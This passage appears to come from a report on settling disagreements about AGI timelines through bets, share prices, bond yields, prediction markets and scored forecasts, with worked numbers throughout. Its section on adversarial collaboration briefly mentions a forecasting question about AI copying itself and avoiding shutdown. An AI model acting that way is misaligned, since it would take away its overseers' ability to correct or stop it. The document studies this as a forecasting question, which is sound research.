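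Unemployment can exceed 8% without AI. It was above 8% when Caplan and Shedlock made their bet in 2010, and it stayed there for about two more years. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a recession unrelated to AI will push the 2027 average above 8% and, if the short-timeline view is right, an independent 10% chance that AI will. The probability of unemployment above 8% is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.9, or 23.5%, on the short-timeline view and 15% on the other. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so if Manheim won $2,000 for his chosen organization, Grilo would still have little reason to change his mind about AI.

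The unemployment rate can also miss jobs that AI has replaced, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Imagine 100 people in the labor force, four of them unemployed. AI replaces eight workers. If all eight look for new jobs, unemployment rises to 12%. If six of them give up and leave the labor force, it rises only to 6 / 94, or 6.4%, and Grilo wins. DeBoer's condition on how many people aged 25–54 are in the labor force would catch a large drop of this kind.

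Manheim and Grilo signed their bet without agreeing on what to do if the data became unreliable. They named the Federal Reserve's public database, FRED, as their source, and Grilo's default was to use whatever rate it reported. Manheim later worried that the government might have political reasons to stop collecting the figures or to change them, and suggested choosing an arbiter or cancelling the bet. Grilo was willing, provided they both agreed that the change was significant. They should have settled this before signing, since whoever is winning on the published figures will have little reason to agree that a change is significant.

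People who want to bet on AI rather than the next recession can require unemployment and output to rise together. Kwa observed that AGI would have to push unemployment above 8% during the economic upswing it created, whereas in an ordinary recession unemployment rises while output falls. Manheim and Grilo might therefore have done better to require unemployment above 8% in a year when real GDP per person was also, using Moll's rule, at least 6% above its previous peak. Requiring only a new peak would be too weak, because by 2012 US output had recovered from the financial crisis while unemployment was still around 8%.

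The combined condition is much less likely to be met than the original, so Manheim would need far better odds than 2:1. If he thought most of his chance of winning came from a possible recession, he might not want the bet at all. The two men would then know before 2028 that they mostly disagreed about the American economy.

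## Shares, interest rates and prediction markets in place of a private bet

A private bet needs an opponent, agreed terms and some way to collect. A financial market supplies all three, and a trader can profit long before AGI arrives, as soon as other investors change their minds. But share prices, interest rates and even prediction-market prices depend on much besides AGI.

### Buying shares in AI companies

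In the forum thread about her forecast, Yarrow Bouchard argued that anyone willing to bet on AGI within seven years should be just as willing to put the same money into AI companies. That follows only if four other things are true:

- **The companies she picks capture the gains.** Competition could drive down the price of AI, or lenders could end up with the profits. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026 by mid-August, as Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports. That is double the total for 2025.
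- **The price doesn't already include those gains.** Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 with AGI and $100 without it. If it costs $550, other investors already give AGI about a 50% chance, and a buyer who agrees with them has found no bargain.
- **Her property rights survive.** A government might nationalize the company or tax away most of its profits.
- **The money is still useful.** A low *u*, the value of a dollar after AGI relative to a dollar in a world without it, hurts a shareholder as much as a bettor.

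Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance within seven years. If it arrives, she thinks her shares are equally likely to rise tenfold or become worthless. If it doesn't, they lose half their value. She expects $100 of shares to become 0.25 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $50 = $275, while $100 in a safe investment at 5% would grow to $141. But if *u*, the value to her of a dollar after AGI relative to a dollar without it, is 0.1, the shares are worth $50 to her and the safe investment is worth $77. The shares are the better choice only if *u* is above about 0.25.

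She can partly avoid this problem by selling before AGI arrives. She is then betting that other investors will come to share her view while money still matters.

Money might also matter more after AGI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which automation redirects income from workers to whoever controls the AI systems, and each household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth when the technology is invented. Someone who expects this should set *u* above 1 and has a strong reason to own shares.

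### Betting against AI shares

A skeptic could instead sell AI shares short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back later for less. But he would be betting on profits and timing. If he shorts $1,000 of shares and AI companies make large profits from software far less capable than AGI, the price could triple and he would lose $2,000. Even if the price later collapsed, his broker might already have forced him to close the position.

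He could also make money while being wrong about AGI. In October 2026, the bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, fell below 80 cents on the dollar. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that operators of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return. Gartner projects $3.6 trillion. Three weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anyone who had bet against CoreWeave's bonds would have made money that month, but the profit would not have shown that AGI was any further away.

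Two people can also agree about AGI and disagree about the market. Suppose both give AGI a 60% chance by 2033. One thinks there is a 50% chance that AI shares will halve by the end of 2028, because the companies have borrowed too much, and the other thinks the chance is 15%. If the first stakes $1,000 on a crash against the other's $2,000, the first expects to gain $500 and the second $550, so both have reason to bet, but their disagreement is about debt and revenue rather than AGI.

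A crash would still matter for AGI if it cut off the money for new data centers. Yardeni says doubts about returns are already raising borrowing costs, which could slow investment. Suppose the first bettor gives AGI a 50% chance if there is a crash and 70% if there isn't. A crash would lower her forecast by only 10 points, from 60% to 50%. The two bettors should compare their forecasts with and without a crash before they bet, since the gap shows how much they would learn about AGI from a crash.

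### Why expected AGI should raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose looking at real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates, so the real interest rate should rise whether investors expect AGI to go well or badly.

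The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. *ρ* measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and it rises with the risk of death. *σ* measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. With *ρ* = 1% and *σ* = 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists' estimates of *σ* range from about 0.2 to 2. Even with *σ* = 2, growth of 30% would mean a real rate of 16%.

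The Ramsey rule assumes that people know the future. A more general formula, the Euler equation, allows for uncertainty:

1 = *β* × *s* × E[*m*₁ / *m*₀] × (1 + *r*)

*β* measures patience, and *s* is the chance of surviving until next year. *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the values of an extra dollar of spending this year and next year, and E is the average over all possible outcomes.

1. If people expect to be richer next year, an extra dollar will be worth less to them then. *m*₁ falls, so *r* must rise to keep the right-hand side equal to 1.
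2. If AI might kill everyone, *s* falls and *r* must rise again. A 5% annual risk of extinction adds about five percentage points.
3. If AI makes some people's futures much worse, *m*₁ is very high in those futures. People save in case they end up there, which pushes *r* down. With *σ* = 1, an extra two points of expected growth have no effect on *r* if the standard deviation of growth also rises from zero to 20 points.

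Share prices are harder to interpret. A catastrophe would make shares worthless, and even good news can lower their price. Suppose a company's dividends grow at the same rate as the economy, so a share is worth its dividend divided by (*r* − *g*). With *ρ* = 1% and *σ* = 0.5, raising growth from 2% to 3% raises *r* from 5% to 7%. That raises *r* − *g* from 3% to 4%, so the share loses a quarter of its value.

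### How high should interest rates be?

AGI can affect interest rates even if investors aren't certain it will arrive. If they give it a probability *p* of arriving within *N* years, and expect a dollar then to be only *u* times as useful as it would be without AGI, the price today of a bond that pays one dollar in *N* years falls to 1 − *p*(1 − *u*) times what it would otherwise be. Its yield, the annual return to someone who buys it now, therefore rises by −ln(1 − *p*(1 − *u*)) / *N*.

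For the table, suppose AGI arrives in seven years and raises growth from 2% to 30%. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to income, *u* is about 0.48 when a ten-year bond pays out and almost 0 when a 30-year bond does.

| Investors' probability of AGI in seven years | Rise in ten-year real yield | Rise in 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 0.35 points |
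| 25% | 1.4 points | 0.95 points |
| 50% | 3.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 6.3 points | 7.6 points |

The US ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If investors gave this kind of AGI a 50% chance, the yield without that prospect would have to be about −0.1%, which is hard to believe in a growing economy with heavy government borrowing. If they gave it 10%, the yield without that prospect would be about 2.4%, which is unremarkable. The yield is therefore good evidence that investors as a group put the chance well below 50%, but you can't tell from it whether their estimate is closer to Bouchard's 0.1% or to 10%.

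Yields on bonds of different lengths also show what investors expect for particular years. On 23 November, real yields were 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for thirty, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). The first two imply a rate of about 2 × 2.78 − 2.58 = 2.98% for the years from late 2031 to late 2036. Under the Ramsey rule with the same *ρ* and *σ* as before, that rate corresponds to growth of 2% a year during the period when a short-timeline forecaster expects AGI to transform the economy.

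Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the argument, calls it "a simple gut check" in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March. He thinks yields show that investors don't confidently expect 30% growth soon, but says that expectations of even 5% growth, which would itself be astounding, would be hard to detect. Someone who expects AGI by 2033 but slow adoption afterwards therefore need not disagree with bond investors.

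### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable. Chow and colleagues accept that an extra dollar might keep its value if AI keeps inventing new things to buy, as in Philip Trammell's model of measured growth. It might also keep its value if people care only about being richer than their neighbors, since growth that lifts everyone equally would leave them no more satisfied. Both objections apply only to good outcomes, so expected extinction would still raise rates.

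People who fear a catastrophe will still plan for the futures in which they survive. This is another objection, but the Euler equation already accounts for it. At a 50% chance of survival, saving is worth half as much to them as it would be if survival were certain, so they save less but still save something.

Investors may also be wrong. When Chow and colleagues first published the argument, they said low long-term rates meant either that AGI was decades away or that investors were badly underestimating it. A forecaster who believes the second can try to profit by shorting long-term bonds. If the 30-year real yield rises by one percentage point, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about 26% of its value. She would profit when investors changed their minds, before AGI arrived. But if they never do, or if they react to AI progress in some other way, she could lose money even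 if she is right about AGI.

### What happened to bond yields when AI improved

Chow and colleagues found that countries' real interest rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth, and that higher rates tend to precede faster growth. But their data include no growth rates close to 30%.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested the connection with AI more directly. They looked at US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks.

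They then split the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where it did, but not around the other 13. The simple argument predicts the opposite. A forecaster who had shorted 20-year bonds before a typical release would have lost roughly 2%.

The finding is fairly robust. It remains statistically significant if you drop any one release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, but not if you drop certain sets of two or three. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, the overall result is significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release but not over 30.

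In the simple model, the drop means that an average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the annual chance of extinction or boundless plenty by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases that adds up to 1.5 or 2.9 points, which is implausibly large. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields:

- AI may enrich shareholders while the people who buy bonds expect lower wages, and so save more.
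- AI may enrich people who are already wealthy, and they save a large share of what they gain.
- Faster growth may make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, so investors accept a lower return. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose this in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. But the cost of insuring against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against it.

Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This may mean that investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how fast it is improving.

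If any of these explanations is right, a low yield is weaker evidence for long timelines than it appears. Investors could be taking AGI more seriously each year and buying more bonds as a result.

AI news also does not explain why real rates have risen since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied estimates of the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point, but their estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI releases. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and the rest is unexplained. This method would miss anything investors learned about AI on other days.

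Ten-year real yields rose by about another percentage point in the year to November 2026, and analysts disagree about why. In Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*, the bank ING attributes about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and about 70% of that fifth to hopes of faster growth. If those shares apply to the whole rise, hopes of faster growth added about 0.14 points. On the assumptions behind the table, yields would rise by that much if investors raised their probability of AGI by about three percentage points, but investors could equally be expecting a modest rise in productivity.

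The pattern of bond yields across maturities doesn't look like a growing belief in AGI either. Morningstar's *What's Actually Driving Bond Yields Higher* (2026) finds that the two-year yield rose by 1.17 points in 2026 and the 30-year yield by only 0.49. If investors had started to expect AGI in 2033, the two-year yield should barely have moved. Morningstar attributes much of the rise to AI spending in an economy already near full capacity, and building data centers can raise interest rates whether or not they ever produce AGI.

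### Prices in prediction markets

Traders can bet on AGI directly in prediction markets. Sarma and colleagues report that these markets' central estimates for AGI fall in the 2030s. For distant events, though, the price can differ greatly from what traders believe.

Suppose a contract pays $1 on 1 January 2033 if AGI exists by then. A "yes" and a "no" contract together cost $1, and the exchange pays no interest. Traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere, which would turn $1 into $1.34 over six years.

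1. If "yes" costs 10 cents, "no" costs 90 cents. A skeptic who is certain that AGI won't arrive would turn 90 cents into $1, a return of 1.8% a year. He does better to leave his money where it is.
2. He gains from buying "no" only if it costs less than $1 / 1.34, or about 75 cents. "Yes" must then cost more than 25 cents.
3. A few enthusiasts can therefore keep the price near 25%, even if everyone else is sure that AGI won't arrive.

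Likewise, nobody gains by holding "yes" to the deadline if it costs more than 75 cents, however certain they are. The same problem ruled out a private bet with money in escrow, but an exchange can largely solve it by paying interest on the money it holds.

Interest doesn't correct for the low value of money after AGI, which has the opposite effect and pushes the price of "yes" down. With *u* at 0.1, traders who give AGI a 50% chance would pay only about 9 cents for "yes", just as they would need 10:1 odds in a private bet. A price of 10% could therefore come from traders who give AGI a 10% chance and expect money to keep its value, or from traders who give it a 50% chance and expect money to lose most of its value.

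**Thin trading and manipulation.** In a market with few traders, one buyer can move the price a long way. Suppose the right price is 10% and somebody pushes it up to 20%, perhaps because a private bet depends on the price or because a company wants to seem close to AGI. Anyone who corrects the price must buy "no" at 80 cents for an expected payment of 90 cents, a return of 2% a year over six years. That is too low to be worthwhile unless they expect the price to fall back soon. In an election market, the same trade would earn 12.5% in a few weeks.

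**Narrow criteria.** Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so none is locked up, but their forecasts still depend on the wording of each question. Since autumn 2023, they have given "Will there be human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?" a probability above 95%. In October 2026, their median date for the first general AI system was November 2030. Of the 30 model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied, 13 moved the general AI forecast later, but only two lowered the probability of parity before 2040. The number of forecasters also varies by question. In June 2026, more than 1,900 people had forecast the general AI question, but only 144 had forecast when world output would first grow by more than 30% in a year.

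### Using the prices in an argument about AGI

For two people who put AGI by 2033 at 0.1% and 50%, the prices are useful for different parts of the dispute.

| Price | What they can infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| AI company's shares | Whether investors expect large profits | Whether those profits need AGI |
| Ten-year real yield | Investors are not confident of explosive growth or extinction within the decade | Whether they give it 0.1% or 10%, and whether AGI could arrive without either |
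| Prediction market that pays no interest | Some traders disagree strongly, about AGI or about what money will be worth afterwards, if the price is between 25% and 75% and both sides plan to hold to the deadline | What most traders believe |
| Metaculus forecast | What a crowd expects for one exact wording | Whether the crowd would stake money on it |

They could also bet on one of these prices. The ten-year real yield's record high is 4.41%, reached in January 2000, according to *US-Anleihen*. On the table's assumptions, it would rise by about 2.5 percentage points, to around 5.4%, if investors raised their probability of AGI from 10% to 50%. A short-timeline forecaster who expects investors to be convinced by 2030 could bet that the yield will pass 5% by then. If she won, she would collect while money was still useful, and neither side would have to define AGI. But she could win because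 of a government debt crisis unrelated to AGI, and she would lose if AGI took investors by surprise.

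## Settling the disagreement with shorter forecasts and joint research

A seven-year bet on AGI produces one result, at the end, and the absence of AGI would be only about twice as likely under Yarrow Bouchard's 0.1% forecast as under another forecaster's 50%. To learn more, and sooner, two people can forecast a series of smaller events and agree beforehand on what each result would mean for AGI.

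### How much evidence would close the gap

Probabilities this far apart are easier to compare as odds. A probability of 0.1% is odds of 1:999, and 50% is odds of 1:1. You update on new evidence by multiplying the old odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio, so moving from 0.1% to 50% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 999.

A single result within two years is unlikely to be that strong. Suppose instead that Bouchard sees several independent surprises, each three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2033 as if it won't.

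| Surprises so far | Her odds | Her probability of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3:999 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9:999 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27:999 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 81:999 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 243:999 | 20% |
| 6 | 729:999 | 42% |
| 7 | 2,187:999 | 69% |

Bouchard passes 50% at the seventh surprise. By then, the forecaster who started at 50% has reached odds of 2,187:1, or 99.95%. If both accept the same likelihood ratios, the forecaster's odds are always 999 times Bouchard's, so their probabilities never match, but enough evidence in one direction makes the difference unimportant.

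They may disagree about the likelihood ratios. If Bouchard thinks AI is equally likely to pass a benchmark whether or not AGI is near, her ratio is 1, and the result shouldn't change her forecast.

The surprises must also be independent. Results from related benchmarks are not, so seven surprising results from them provide little more evidence than one. At the start of 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index combined 37 benchmarks, and Ajeya Cotra could use a forecast of the index to estimate a likely score on each. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she estimated that an index of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the original version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

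Suppose AI progress over the next two years will be either fast or slow. The chance that it is fast is 75% if AGI will arrive by 2033 and 25% if it won't. AI systems beat the target on each benchmark 90% of the time when progress is fast and 10% of the time when it is slow. The likelihood ratio for beating one target is then 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. If they beat all seven targets, multiplying the seven ratios gives 377, which would raise Bouchard's probability of AGI by 2033 from 0.1% to 27%. But all seven results together can only show that progress was fast, so the true combined ratio is just under 3 and her probability should rise to 0.3%.

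### Writing the questions together

Two people with different forecasts could proceed like this:

1. Each side separately writes down the two or three cruxes that matter most to its forecast, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research.
2. Together they turn each crux into one or two questions that will resolve within 6 to 24 months, with terms as strict as those of a bet.
3. For each question, each side records how probable a "yes" is if AGI will arrive by 2033, and how probable it is if AGI won't.
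4. Each side calculates its overall probability of a "yes", and what its AGI forecast would be after either answer.
5. They drop any question that would hardly change either side's odds, and check that the remaining ones don't all depend on the same cause.
6. They date and publish the numbers. As each question resolves, they score the forecasts and revise their probabilities of AGI. Anyone who departs from the promised revision has to explain why.

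Suppose the question is whether AI will finish most of the month-long office tasks on the AA-Briefcase benchmark by the end of 2027. Both sides think a "yes" is 90% likely if AGI will arrive by 2033 and 30% likely if it won't.

| | Forecaster at 50% | Skeptic at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability of "yes" | 60% | 30% |
| Probability of AGI after "yes" | 75% | 0.3% |
| Probability of AGI after "no" | 12.5% | 0.014% |

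Each side can check its own numbers, because the two possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. For the forecaster, 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%. Someone whose present forecast is 50% but whose numbers average 40% already expects to lower her forecast, and should do it now.

A "yes" multiplies both the forecaster's and the skeptic's odds by 3, and a "no" divides them by 7. Either answer moves the forecaster's probability by at least 25 percentage points and the skeptic's by a fraction of one point. Over two years the forecaster will therefore seem to change her mind much more, but this doesn't mean the skeptic is being stubborn.

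People's own jobs are a good source of questions that don't all depend on benchmarks. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each of three work tasks, then forecast when it would succeed. The staff member gave AI a 10% chance of rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. For writing a publishable article, with two rounds of comments from colleagues, the forecast was a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about the start of 2029. The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. One AI system copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

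Two people who disagree about AGI could each contribute a few such tasks and run them together every six months. Both would see how much help the AI got, which is hard to learn from a company's announcement. But an AI that succeeded at all three tasks would still not have automated the writer's job, because people shift to the work AI still does badly. A skeptic can reasonably give such results a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3, but not 50.

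Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should make people reconsider. For example, they think people with long timelines should revise their assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research.

### Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule is proper if people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Suppose you think an event has probability *p* but you report *q*. Your expected Brier score is

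*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* = *p*. Scoring people by the plain distance between forecast and outcome would not be proper. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely would expect to miss by 0.48 if she reported 60%, but by only 0.4 if she reported 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

The log score is also proper. The version used here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened, so lower is again better. Suppose the two sides forecast four events for the end of 2027, and two of them happen.

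| Event | Forecaster | Skeptic | Happened? | Brier scores | Log scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-run shop makes a profit over six months | 60% | 10% | No | 0.36 and 0.01 | 0.92 and 0.11 |
| AI finishes most of AA-Briefcase | 80% | 30% | Yes | 0.04 and 0.49 | 0.22 and 1.20 |
| OpenAI or Google reports that AI has doubled its pace of research | 70% | 20% | Yes | 0.09 and 0.64 | 0.36 and 1.61 |
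| AI working alone invents a training method that a rival company adopts | 40% | 5% | No | 0.16 and 0.00 | 0.51 and 0.05 |
| Average | | | | 0.16 and 0.29 | 0.50 and 0.74 |

The forecaster does better on both measures. The difference between their log scores also gives a likelihood ratio. Her total is 0.96 lower than the skeptic's, and e^0.96 ≈ 2.6, so if the questions were independent, she assigned this set of results 2.6 times the probability he did. An onlooker who had trusted them equally should now favor her view of 2027 by 2.6 to one. How much that matters for AGI depends on the numbers they wrote down in step 3.

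The Brier and log scores differ most for very low probabilities. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 0.1% chance and someone who gave it 1% get almost the same Brier score, 0.998 and 0.980, but their log scores are 6.9 and 4.6. People who disagree about whether something has a 1% or a 0.1% chance should therefore use the log score. Nobody should report 0% under it, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

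If a prize goes to whoever scores better, even a proper scoring rule can reward exaggeration, because someone who is behind can improve their chance of winning by making extreme forecasts. Bettors who want to add money can avoid this by making the payment proportional to the difference in scores.

### Debates between experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether argument alone can resolve disagreements like this one. Between June and October 2022, it brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. It rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

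Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, and that the experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their existing views because nobody would score the long-range forecasts for decades.

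By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
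| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results would favor the experts by about 65 to one if they were independent, but by closer to the 3.7 to one from the Olympiad alone if they all came from one surprise about how fast AI would improve.

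Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, but the experts overestimated green technology more than the superforecasters did. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

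People who did well on these questions did not share a particular view of the long-term risks, so a good general record doesn't help much in deciding whom to believe about AGI. Questions about the specific points behind the AGI disagreement might help more, since many of the 38 were about weapons or climate technology. A more relevant question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, will resolve by 2030. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favor the experts by nine to one, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one.

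The Institute then tried a more focused method, adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree do the research together and agree on what evidence would count. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the Institute published in 2024, describes a collaboration with 22 participants. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts, such as whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

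Neither group moved far toward the other. They expected one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The researchers concluded that misunderstandings and different expectations for the years before 2030 explained little of the disagreement. Much of it was about speed, since the groups gave fairly similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years (40% for the worried group and 30% for the skeptics).

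Two people who disagree about AGI by 2033 have a better chance of finding useful questions, because much of what leads to AGI by then would have to happen before 2030. The study is still a reason to expect their views to converge slowly. If each question closed 5% of the remaining gap between them, it would take 14 questions to halve the gap.

### The expert panel's newest forecasts

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of its questions are about events that people can check. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard probabilities of extinction from AI as too unreliable to guide policy. But Narayanan advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are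 (still) too unreliable to inform policy*.

The panel's newest AGI forecasts, from April and May 2026, use a strict definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as that person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, so the typical expert is far from both Bouchard and the forecaster at 50%. The superforecasters' median date is slightly earlier, 2047.

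These are forecasts of what the panel will think, which may lag behind what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this distinction before. After outside criticism, it had to revise its account of an earlier question that involved predicting other people's judgments, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel also measures how much people change their minds just from watching events. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups roughly halved in nine months, whereas the 2022 debate had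 barely moved either side. Still, 74% of individuals ended within one point of their first rating.

The forecasts still lagged behind the technology. The median expert expected the best AI to reach an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the results of another round, whose questions all addressed whether AI-driven research could cause an explosion in AI's abilities. A later survey, in May and June 2026, asked for forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2026 if progress is slow and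 $31 billion if it is rapid. Two people can use the same format to find out whether they disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what will happen when it does.

### What past predictions got wrong

Annual records of AI predictions show errors in both directions. Taylor found that most of the predictions she collected about 2025 were too optimistic about AI. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and one programmer offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of the year. But people who make striking predictions about the near future usually expect a lot from AI, so a collection of such predictions will contain more overestimates than a survey would.

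Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the opposite when looking mainly at forecasters who had all answered the same questions. Over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but you would have done well by assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

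| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Taylor judged this false in the relevant sense | Too fast |
| Cotra: scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025 | Lower than she expected on nearly all of them | Too fast |
| Cotra: AI companies' revenue running at $17 billion a year in December 2025 | $30.5 billion | Too slow |
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
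| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue running at $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |

Todd gave two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the older, slower one. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

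Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how to keep a record that is easy to check. In January she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. If she was well calibrated, AI would be able to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By August it had clearly done two of the easier tasks, probably a third, and arguably one of the harder ones. She estimated in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected.

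She didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as her 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so she treated her surprise as fairly weak evidence for those events.

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Aidan McLau, an AI developer, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve one in 2025, but none did. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

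The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof he had developed with Claude. Two organizations that maintain proof-checking software certified it the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). McLau's date was less than 11 months too early, and the survey's median was about 28 years too late.

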